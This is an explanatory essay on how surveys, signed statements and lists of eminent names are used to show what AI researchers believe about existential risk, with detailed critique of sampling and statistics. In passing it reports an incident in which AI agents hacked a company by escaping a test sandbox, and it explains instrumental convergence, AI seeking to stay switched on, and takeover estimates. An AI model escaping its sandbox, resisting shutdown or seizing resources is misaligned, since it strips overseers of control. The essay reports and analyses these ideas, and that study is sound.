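# Who counts as an expert on AI risk, and how expert opinion is used to show that a belief is widespread

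## What a claim about expert belief says, and how a survey tests it

People who study or build artificial intelligence disagree about how dangerous it may become, and others have tried to measure that disagreement for more than a decade. They have sent questionnaires to thousands of researchers, gathered signatures from famous ones, written to professors individually and polled the public. Most readers see the results only as a single sentence about what "experts" or "AI researchers" believe, and each side of the argument prefers a different sentence.

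In January 2024, the *Washington Examiner* ran a story headlined "AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim". It was about a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. A team at University College London (UCL) later ran its own survey. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answered, "Our survey suggests not". The full paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), reported that only 3 per cent of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. Each survey drew responses from thousands of people who write papers on AI. Probably neither team got it wrong, though their findings seem to conflict. Looking at each part of the claims shows why.

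### What existential risk means

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. This includes a world where people survive but can never again decide what happens to them, but not a disaster that kills a million people if humanity recovers from it.

Surveys of AI risk ask about different outcomes. AI Impacts asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* used nearly the same outcome for its poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, but added a deadline of 2050, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. A 2022 forecasting tournament counted only outcomes in which fewer than 5,000 humans survive, according to AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), so it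 excluded those in which many people survive but have no power. "Catastrophic" usually covers much less severe outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to turn catastrophic within five years, but a loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to qualify, so that 10 per cent is not comparable with the *Examiner*'s 5 per cent.

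### Evidence that a belief is true, and evidence that it is widespread

People may quote expert opinion as evidence that a belief is true, reasoning that if those who know the subject think AI could end humanity, perhaps it could. They may also quote it as evidence that the belief is widespread, not confined to a few eccentrics. Speakers often use the same number for both purposes in one conversation, and may not notice the switch.

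People have long confused how many experts hold a view with whether the view is true. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, began emailing researchers about AI risk. In his invitation, preserved in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, he said his purpose was "to estimate the academic awareness and perception of risks from AI". Under his interview with the neural-network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (XiXiDu 2011, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*), one reader objected that experts in 1960 would probably have expected human-level AI by about 1980, and that taxi drivers would make better forecasters. Another replied that Kruel wanted to know what mainstream academics think, whether or not they are right. The poor track record is a serious objection to using expert opinion as evidence of truth, but it has no bearing on how many experts hold the opinion.

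Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, writes in the organization's *FAQ* that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. Her main argument is about prevalence. People have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would reassure the public if it were true, but the survey answers show that it isn't. O'Donovan and colleagues object that her survey treats researchers as having "privileged access to relevant knowledge", though the two sides disagree less here than their headlines suggest. They still differ over Grace's further point that policy always rests on somebody's guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's.

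A sample can be good evidence of how common a view is but poor evidence of whether it is right, or the reverse. If a pollster draws 2,000 names at random from everyone who publishes on AI and nearly all of them reply, she learns what the field thinks, even if most of them have barely considered the risk. If she instead spends a week with five people who have worked on the problem for twenty years, she may learn a lot about the risk, but she won't learn how common their view is.

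The number of respondents also matters differently for prevalence and for truth. Each additional randomly chosen respondent makes the estimate of how common a belief is more precise, but she adds evidence that the belief is true only to the extent that she reached her view independently of the others. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. They warn that the answers are "not independent judgments", since the models probably echo their training data, which includes published expert polls. The 241 answers may therefore add little to those polls. Human researchers also read the same papers and news as each other, so their answers too count for somewhat less as evidence of truth than independent ones would.

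### The parts of a claim, with ten respondents

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, made a typical claim about expert belief in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). He said the median view among AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts is something like "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". He was citing the newest round of the survey, in which the median had risen from 5 to 10 per cent.

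The target population, the group the claim is about, is AI researchers. The sampling frame is the list from which the organisers invited people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey, describes it as researchers who published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About a tenth of those invited replied, in December 2024. Scher either gets these details right or omits them harmlessly, but he misdescribes the question. Respondents gave a probability for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, which is broader than everybody dying, and nobody knows how they divided their 10 per cent between the two outcomes.

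An invented example shows how much each part can change a result. Suppose the target population is the 400 people who do AI research in a small country. The organisers have no list of all 400, so they use the author list of the national AI conference, which has 100 names. The other 300 work at firms that don't publish, or publish elsewhere, and have no chance of taking part, whatever they think.

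Of the 100 people invited, 16 start the questionnaire and 12 finish it. The organisers discard two who turn out never to have worked on AI, which leaves ten. The response rate, the share of those invited who answered, is therefore 16, 12 or 10 per cent, depending on whether one counts questionnaires started, completed or analysed. Published rates for the same survey can differ in this way. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent for their survey, which counts every questionnaire begun, while AI Impacts gives the same survey 4 per cent, about the rate from counting only the questionnaires analysed.

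The ten respondents answer two questions. The first is "How likely is it that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad?" This is a prompted question, because the risk that respondents judge is included in the question. The second is "What one thing worries you most about AI?" This is an open question, because respondents answer in their own words and no risk is named.

| Respondent | Chance of extinction or similar | Main worry |
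|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | Hype |
| B | 0% | Bias |
| C | 1% | Misinformation |
| D | 1% | Jobs |
| E | 5% | Misuse |
| F | 5% | Misinformation |
| G | 8% | Jobs |
| H | 10% | Misuse |
| I | 20% | Concentration of power |
| J | 90% | Extinction |

The median is the middle answer. With ten people it is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, which here is 5 per cent. The mean is the sum of the answers, 140, divided by ten, which is 14 per cent. J's answer accounts for most of the gap. If J had said 30 instead of 90, the mean would drop to 8 and the median would not change. AI Impacts' survey results are skewed in the same way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent on the main extinction question. IFLScience wrongly reported the mean as 5 per cent.

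The other common summary is the share of researchers at or above a threshold, which depends heavily on the threshold chosen. Six of the ten put the risk at 5 per cent or more, so "most researchers see at least a 5 per cent chance of extinction or similar" is correct. But six also put it at 5 per cent or less, and only three put it at 10 per cent or more.

One in ten names extinction as the main worry. "Most researchers see a real chance of catastrophe" and "only 10 per cent are most worried about extinction" both accurately describe the same ten people. Respondent I puts the chance of disaster at one in five but worries more about who will own the technology, perhaps because that seems nearer or more certain. The 5 per cent and 3 per cent headlines are compatible in the same way.

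In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 authors of AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, 63.7 per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Most respondents thought the major risks came from how people might use AI.

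Neither type of question is neutral. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it focused on extinction without specifying any mechanism. People with no settled view may still give a number when prompted, and small changes in wording can shift that number greatly. When AI Impacts asked for the date by which machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the answers gave a 50% chance by 2042, but when it asked about the date by which every occupation could be automated, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. An open question avoids suggesting a particular risk, but if it allows only one worry, it cannot record a second, however serious.

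Some people refuse to give a number. In the *Svenska Dagbladet* poll, a group of respondents said that far too little is known for an estimate. A median covers only those who name a figure, so this respectable position tends to be missing from the headline.

The remaining 84 people never opened the questionnaire. Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. If the 84 resemble the ten, the low response rate only makes the estimate rougher. If all 84 would have said 1 per cent, the true median for the list is 1 per cent and the mean about 2.4, and the survey is badly wrong. We can't tell from the response rate alone which case holds. The bias could run in either direction. People worried about AI may be more eager to reply, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility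 that surveys over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

Survey organisers look for indirect signs of whether alarmed people were more likely to respond. Grace looked only at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, since they were unlikely to have joined the survey out of alarm. Their median answer was still 5 per cent, which is good evidence that alarmed volunteers did not produce the headline figure. But the result is a problem for anyone who uses the figure as evidence that the belief is true, because people who had discussed the subject a few times at most gave the same median answer as everyone else.

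### Why every list of experts is open to attack

A pollster who wants the views of British doctors can start from the medical register. AI has no licence, compulsory exam or professional body that everyone must join, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that they had no readily available list of AI researchers to sample from. Anyone surveying AI experts therefore has to choose a criterion for expertise, which people who dislike the result can dispute.

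Surveys usually identify experts by their publications, but this can produce very different lists. AI Impacts sent its latest invitations to 19,874 addresses drawn from one year of papers at its six venues. The UCL team collected 165,226 authors from four years of papers in the AI-related sections of arXiv, an online repository for research papers, and invited a random 99,516 of them. The UCL list includes social scientists who study AI and scientists who only apply it, and 32 respondents said their job did not involve AI. The AI Impacts organisers think their narrower list probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at those venues.

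Defining experts by where they work would include those people. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, relied on this definition when he wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). But company staff have a financial and career stake in the technology, and those who speak in public are self-selected.

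Choosing experts by their honours gives a short list of well-known people. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun share a Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Hinton and Bengio both signed a 2023 statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, while LeCun considers the fear of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. Three people are too few for a majority among them to show what experts in general believe.

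A survey could instead count as experts only people who know the arguments for worrying about AI. Only 21 per cent of the AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. That may mean the arguments persuade people who hear them, or that people who are already worried seek them out. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish these explanations, so restricting the sample to people who know the arguments might select for expertise or for agreement with them.

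A forecasting record is the sign of expertise least tied to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* compares the answers of experts with those of superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The objection is that those records come from questions that resolve within a few years, and skill at these may not carry over to predicting an event that has never happened.

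Combining the criteria does not solve the problem. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the 272 "international AI experts" who rated the 24 risks included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as researchers, and two worked for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Organisers can also misapply a definition they have chosen. The 2022 tournament invited Zach Stein-Perlman as an AI expert, but AI Impacts says he was not one.

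## Lists of eminent names and the question of who is an elite computer scientist

The simplest way to argue about what experts believe is to name some of them. This requires no survey, and readers can easily see that a Berkeley professor or a Turing Award winner probably understands computers. People on both sides of the dispute over AI risk have argued this way for more than a decade.

### The lists of 2015

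By early 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had all publicly said that advanced AI might threaten humanity. Ramez Naam, a writer who had managed AI researchers at Microsoft, replied with *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He pointed out that none of the three was an AI researcher and quoted four people who were.

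Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that the frightening scenario confuses intelligence with autonomy, because making a computer smarter does not give it goals of its own. Michael Littman of Brown University worried about trading algorithms crashing the economy, but thought it unrealistic that computers would wake up and turn on us. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of research, said that most people who ask what would stop a superintelligent machine from removing its own safeguards are not AI researchers. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to consciousness.

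In these quotations, only Etzioni and Littman reject the danger. LeCun is talking about who raises the question, and Ng is talking about consciousness, which most people who worry about AI don't think a dangerous system would need.

The blogger Scott Alexander soon answered with a counter-list. He had followed the subject since 2007, and by his account sceptics kept raising the standard for whose opinion counted. At first they wanted to hear from anyone besides internet cranks. Once Gates and Hawking had spoken, they wanted real experts in the field. Alexander therefore set out his criteria before his names. Each person had to work on AI and be either a full professor at a good university with many highly cited papers or a very well respected scientist in industry. Each also had to have made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligent AI or about a near-term "singularity",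 meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence.

Ten of the people he named were alive:

- Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook
- David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago
- Hans Moravec, a roboticist formerly at Carnegie Mellon
- Shane Legg, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind
- Steve Omohundro, formerly of the University of Illinois
- Murray Shanahan and Andrew Davison, both of Imperial College London
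- Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University
- Jürgen Schmidhuber, whom Kruel had interviewed in 2011
- Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, co-author of the main textbook on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward)

He added two dead pioneers, Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good.

The twelve eminent people on Alexander's list do not all hold the same belief. McAllester thought a singularity would be incredibly dangerous. Moravec expected machines to surpass us by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. Davison wrote that he took the singularity seriously but would mostly state facts and keep his opinions to himself. Alexander's criteria accepted belief in either extreme risk or a near-term singularity, so a reader who assumes all twelve fear extinction will overcount.

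Alexander worried that his list would suggest a field split into believers and sceptics, which he thought was false. He found that the sceptics repeatedly said AI was nowhere near human level and demanding a ban on AI research was foolish. He agreed with both points and said that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. Those leaders wanted a few capable people to start preliminary work, and the sceptics, when pressed, wanted about the same. LeCun had said that even a very unlikely and distant uprising was a reason to think about precautions, as bioethics panels did before genetic engineering was widely used. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom the press often described as a sceptic, told an interviewer that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some effort. According to Alexander, the two sides differed mainly over when to start preparing, which depended on whether AI might improve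 too abruptly for anyone to react.

I think this was a fair reading of the quotations in 2015, but the two sides now disagree about both points that Alexander thought everyone agreed on. He had cited the outgoing director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as a leading believer. The institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, now wants a hard stop on training superhuman systems, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). In 2015 LeCun could cite Yoshua Bengio as agreeing that there was plenty of time, but Bengio now says that human-level AI might be a few years away.

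### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence with a long list of signatures. The signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The list divides them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures".

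Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites several kinds of eminent signatory: the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook; three Turing Award winners; and "the top two most cited computer scientists", Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. It also notes that leaders from Meta had not signed. The trade publication The Decoder called the signatories an "AI elite" in its headline, *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks*.

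At least four of Alexander's ten living names signed: Russell, Legg, McAllester and Omohundro. So did Horvitz, who had been presented as a sceptic in 2015. Some other signatures do little to support a claim about computer scientists, such as those of the musician Grimes, a former prime minister of Nepal, and a director of marketing science at Meta who is listed among the "AI Scientists". The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, which shows that the signers are real people but not how they understood the sentence.

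A signer commits to very little. She accepts that the risk is large enough to be worth reducing and that reducing it deserves the kind of attention pandemics get, but she gives no probability, date, mechanism or policy. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in two could honestly sign the sentence, and so could someone who puts it at one in a thousand. Even at one in a thousand, the expected loss is eight million of the world's eight billion lives, which is on the scale of a severe pandemic.

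Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at Harvard, signed the statement without meaning to say that extinction was possible, and was surprised by headlines about experts warning of it. Two days after the release, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had read the statement as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which he called "a really low bar", and he concluded that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". He also agreed with three critics who guessed that most signers thought runaway AI was still some way off. Another signer similarly said in Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI* that the statement sounds true on quite different views of how serious the problem is.

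We don't know how many signers read the statement as Schneier did. Probably few did, since it includes the word "extinction" and several of the best-known signers have since spoken about extinction at length. But his case shows why we can't treat the number of signatures as the number of people who expect a catastrophe.

The organisers wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it common knowledge that many experts shared this concern. The announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, said the aim was to make existential risk more acceptable to discuss openly. A longer statement would have told readers more about what each signer believed, but fewer people would have signed it, so the short version was better for this purpose. It seems to have worked. Naam had dismissed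 Hawking and Musk as outsiders, but Ng, replying a week later in a letter called *Existential Risk?*, wrote that the signers included scientists he really respected, though he still did not see the risk.

### Definitions of "elite" applied to named people

Both sides say that the best computer scientists agree with them, and each can choose a definition of "best" that seems to support this. The table applies five common definitions to people who signed the 2023 statement and to people who have publicly rejected the worry that AI could wipe out humanity or take over from it. AAAI is the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society that elects distinguished members as Fellows.

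| Definition of elite | Signed the 2023 statement | Rejected the worry in public |
|---|---|---|
| Professor of computer science | Russell, Bengio, McAllester, Dawn Song | Etzioni, Littman, LeCun |
| Most cited | Bengio, Hinton | LeCun |
| Fellow of AAAI | Russell, McAllester | Etzioni, Littman |
| Turing Award | Hinton, Bengio, Martin Hellman, Joseph Sifakis, Andrew Barto | LeCun |
| Chief scientist at a leading company in 2023 | Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI), Legg (Google DeepMind), Horvitz (Microsoft) | LeCun (Meta) |

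Professorship is the loosest of these criteria. There are thousands of computer science professors, so either column could run for pages. Requiring a professorship would also leave out Sutskever, Legg and most of the people who build the largest systems. The remarks by Etzioni and Littman date from 2015, and either may have changed his mind since.

Citation counts look more objective, and at the very top they favour the worried side. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) described Bengio as the most cited living scientist in any field. But the result depends on where the list stops. The two most cited computer scientists are both worried, but if LeCun is added, a third of the group is not. If the elite are the 100 most cited, we can learn almost nothing about their views from the table, because it leaves out nearly all of them.

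The Turing Award is an imperfect guide to AI expertise because it honours work in all areas of computing. The Center for AI Safety's count of three winners included Hellman, who won for cryptography. Sifakis won for methods of checking that hardware and software behave correctly, and the Center lists both men under "Other Notable Figures", not as AI scientists. Barto won for AI, but after he had signed. More than seventy people had received the award by 2023, some of whom had died, so a handful of signatures is weak evidence of what laureates in general believe.

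Counting chief scientists gives different answers in different years. In 2015 Naam could point to LeCun at Facebook and Ng at Baidu, with Legg as the obvious name on the other side. By 2023 three of the four chief scientists in the table had signed. Some of that change may have come from people becoming more worried, and some from a change in which companies were leading, but we can't tell how much each contributed from the names alone.

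Defining elite computer scientists by fellowship has one advantage over the other definitions because the society publishes the full list of Fellows, so anyone who wants to know what they think can ask all of them.

### The three deep-learning laureates

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award for deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, which current AI depends on. Their similar training and standing make them the nearest thing to a controlled comparison among eminent people. All three spoke about the risk in the autumn of 2026.

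Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate". He said it would be very foolish to assume the figure was as low as 1 per cent, but that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* In December 2024 he had said 10 to 20 per cent over thirty years, so he now finds the low end of that range plausible for a period one third as long. In October he told *The Telegraph* that humanity would be "toast" unless developers make AI systems that really care about people, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026).

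Hinton's latest warning, on 11 November, rested partly on the judgement of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who pioneered the training of chatbots on human feedback. Christiano had spoken at lectures that Hinton organises in Toronto. He said that if the laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes, the chance of an AI takeover is something like a coin flip. In La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), Hinton called it terrifying that Christiano thought this might happen within 18 months, and said he would pass the message on to a group of government leaders. A newspaper that cites both men as eminent people who expect trouble soon is therefore not citing two fully independent opinions.

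Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March that it is "not acceptable to deploy dangerous models" that could be used against people or evade human control, IBTimes Australia reported. In November he told CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers".

LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which works on a different kind of AI. He told the journalist Emily Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Asked about the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, he called them "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments where developers run such tests. On 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover of the world is only science fiction, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*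 (박, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24.

LeCun and Bengio disagree less about today's systems than these quotations suggest. LeCun said in Seoul that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, found that deployed systems are not capable of taking control. They disagree about future systems. In a September lecture in Paris, LeCun argued that language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) describes his dispute with the head of Anthropic as starting with the technology that is supposed to produce the danger. He also expects AI to advance gradually in many separate fields, so that no system suddenly becomes powerful enough to dominate people. Bengio says he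 used to think AI would take decades or centuries, but capabilities arrived faster than he expected.

Anyone who cites the laureates as evidence for or against the danger has to settle that technical question first, and the prize all three share does not help with it. Their motives do not settle it either. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, which people often count in his favour. LeCun now runs a company built on an alternative to language models, which might count against him, but he was already playing down the worry in 2015, when he worked at Facebook.

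### MacDonald's ranking by citations

In *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, the blogger Alfred MacDonald tried to do better than quoting famous names. He took answers that experts had given to this question some years earlier on the website Metafact and ranked the experts by how much other scholars cite them. He found ten respondents with expertise in AI, of whom six had answered "unlikely", two "extremely unlikely", one "likely" and one "near certain".

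He then gave each person's citation count and h-index, a common measure of a researcher's output. Someone has an h-index of 40 if 40 of her papers have at least 40 citations each. The eight sceptics had h-indexes of 9, 10, 11, 23, 29, 32, 45 and 67, and the two worried respondents had 17 and 44. MacDonald concluded that considerably more accomplished experts reject the worry.

His own figures don't support this. The median h-index of the eight sceptics is 26, and the midpoint of the two worried respondents is 30.5. The worried pair are also slightly ahead on citations, at about 3,800 against 3,200. The contrast appears only after MacDonald adds two people who hadn't answered on Metafact. He put LeCun, with an h-index of 140, among the sceptics, and Yudkowsky, with 13, among the worried. The median h-index then becomes 29 for the sceptics and 17 for the worried. If he had added Hinton and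 Bengio instead of Yudkowsky, the worried side would have included two people whom the Center for AI Safety ranked as the most cited in computer science.

Without the additions, the count is still eight sceptics out of ten. If Metafact had drawn its experts at random from the whole field, and nothing suggests that it did, the usual 95 per cent interval for the share of sceptics would run from about 44 to 97 per cent, so the field could be anything from evenly split to nearly unanimous.

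The written answers are more useful than the ranking. Scott Fahlman, who chose "extremely unlikely", wrote that a takeover was impossible with the technology of the time or anything likely in the next couple of decades. He added that nobody can rule out such a threat forever, so AI researchers should be thinking about it, and that most already were. This is close to the common ground that Alexander found in 2015. Alan Bundy, who chose "unlikely", wrote that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb, such as an automatic missile defence that starts a nuclear war on a false alarm. Ranking the two men by h-index doesn't show how their arguments differ or whether either would answer the same way today.

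### What lists can and cannot be used for

The main problem with a list is that it doesn't show what share of the field agrees. Suppose, using invented figures, that the world has 5,000 professors of AI and 2 per cent of them fear extinction. An organiser who writes to the right people could still publish 100 professors' names, about the number of AI professors on the 2023 statement when it came out. The same 100 names could come from a field in which nearly everyone fears extinction but most people never got the email. Sceptics' lists have the same problem, and four names, the number Naam gives, are even easier to find.

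Eminent people often try to show what other experts believe by describing their colleagues' views. Russell wrote that senior people who had never shown concern in public were privately coming to take the issue very seriously. Fahlman wrote that all the real AI experts he knew, with two or three exceptions, shared his view that AI is no threat to humanity's existence. Ng reported what most people he talked to thought. All three reports may well have been accurate, since researchers tend to talk to people who think as they do, but each covers only one person's acquaintances.

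People can also pick the criterion after they know the names. IBTimes Australia presented "five leading AI experts" who warn that superintelligence could end the species: Hinton, a Nobel laureate; Bengio, a very highly cited professor; Yudkowsky, the co-founder of an advocacy institute; Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old former Anthropic researcher who had worked on training models for three years; and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. It is hard to find a criterion other than agreement with the headline that includes these five and excludes LeCun. The word "pioneer" is also used loosely. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) applied it to Christiano, whose best-known work includes a 2016 paper on AI safety and who had worried about AI for years before he became famous for anything else. Alexander did better than most because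 he published his criteria and invited readers to correct his entries, though he too was looking for people who agreed.

A computer scientist whose name is missing from the 2023 statement may reject it, may never have seen it, or may avoid group statements, as Schneier did afterwards. LeCun counts as a sceptic because he often says he is one. Most of the others who didn't sign have left no public record that anybody has collected, so a fair count would put them on neither side. Readers tend to assign them to the side they already favour, with believers assuming they are privately anxious and sceptics assuming they have more important concerns.

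The one legitimate use of such lists is to refute a universal claim, and Alexander used his that way. His opponents made a nearly universal claim, that real AI researchers do not worry about superintelligence. One clear counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim, whatever share of researchers are worried. The counterexample has to meet the opponents' own standard of seriousness and actually hold the belief, which rules out Moravec and Schneier. Russell is enough by himself, and since 2023 so is either Hinton or Bengio. Anyone who still says that no serious researcher believes AI could cause human extinction is wrong. LeCun is likewise a counterexample to the claim that everyone who understands the technology is frightened.

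A list of eminent names can refute the claim that no elite computer scientists worry about AI risk, but not the claim that hardly any do. To test the second claim, researchers would have to choose a group of experts before knowing their views and then ask all of them. Researchers have tried this with the 100 most cited authors in AI and with the Fellows of AAAI, and the headlines pointed in opposite directions.

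## Two polls with opposite headlines: Müller and Bostrom against Etzioni

In May 2013 the Oxford philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wrote to the 100 most cited authors in AI and asked, among other things, how human-level AI would turn out for humanity. They put the same questions to three other groups and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad result. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, one of the sceptics Naam had quoted, polled Fellows of AAAI. MIT Technology Review ran his article that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

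The two polls got similar answers where they overlap. Their headlines conflict mainly because Etzioni used data on when experts expected superintelligence to answer whether they thought it was dangerous.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Asking computer scientists about machine takeover was not a new idea. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 of them in Britain and America. About half of those who answered his question on takeover called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Later polls mostly covered the audience of a single conference. Müller and Bostrom wanted a wider picture, so they approached four groups:

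- People who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised. Most did no technical work, and many distrusted grand claims about AI. Of 88 people, 43 answered (49 per cent).
- People who attended two linked conferences at Oxford in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Müller and Bostrom were the hosts. Of 111 people, 72 answered (65 per cent).
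- Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. Of about 250 people, 26 answered (10 per cent).
- The 100 most cited authors in AI according to Microsoft's academic search engine, with living authors substituted for dead ones. Most were senior, and many worked in the United States. Of these, 29 answered.

The poll received 170 answers from 549 invitations, or 31 per cent. Some people belonged to more than one group, and the organisers counted their answers once in each, so slightly fewer than 170 people may have answered.

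The group most committed to the idea of human-level AI was also the most eager to reply. Its members had just met the organisers in person, whereas few of the most cited authors would have known who Müller and Bostrom were. In their invitation to those authors, the organisers said the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which may have put off people who thought the subject silly. They asked for answers "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades and had given a keynote talk in Thessaloniki, refused anyway and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

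Müller and Bostrom checked for this kind of non-response bias by randomly choosing 28 people who hadn't replied, 17 of them from the most cited group, and urging them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from the most cited group expected human-level AI earlier than that group's average, so Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected it later. They acknowledged that three answers out of 28 can't show much, and they compared only the predicted dates, not views on how things would turn out.

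### The questions and each group's answers

The questionnaire defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents first ticked the research approaches that might lead to it. They then gave the years by which they thought there was a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that it would exist, and the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years after that.

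The last main question asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to each outcome, worst first, with the group's median date for human-level AI in the last column.

| Group | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | On balance bad | More or less neutral | On balance good | Extremely good | Year by which human-level AI is 50% likely |
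|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 18% | 17% | 23% | 24% | 17% | 2048 |
| AGI conferences | 24% | 12% | 12% | 25% | 28% | 2040 |
| Greek association | 6% | 13% | 20% | 30% | 31% | 2050 |
| 100 most cited | 8% | 13% | 19% | 40% | 20% | 2050 |
| All | 18% | 13% | 17% | 28% | 24% | 2040 |

The "one in three" comes from adding 18 and 13 in the last row. Among the most cited authors the same sum is 21, or about one in five, and their figure for existential catastrophe alone is less than half the overall one. The overall figure is high because the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 answers. Without them, the average probability of existential catastrophe drops from 18 per cent to about 12. AGI enthusiasts made up 42 per cent of the "experts" because many of them came to Oxford and most of them filled in the form, not because anyone designed the sample that way.

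The groups also disagreed about the technology. In the AGI group, 46 per cent thought that whole brain emulation, or copying a human brain in software, might contribute most to human-level AI, compared with none of the most cited authors.

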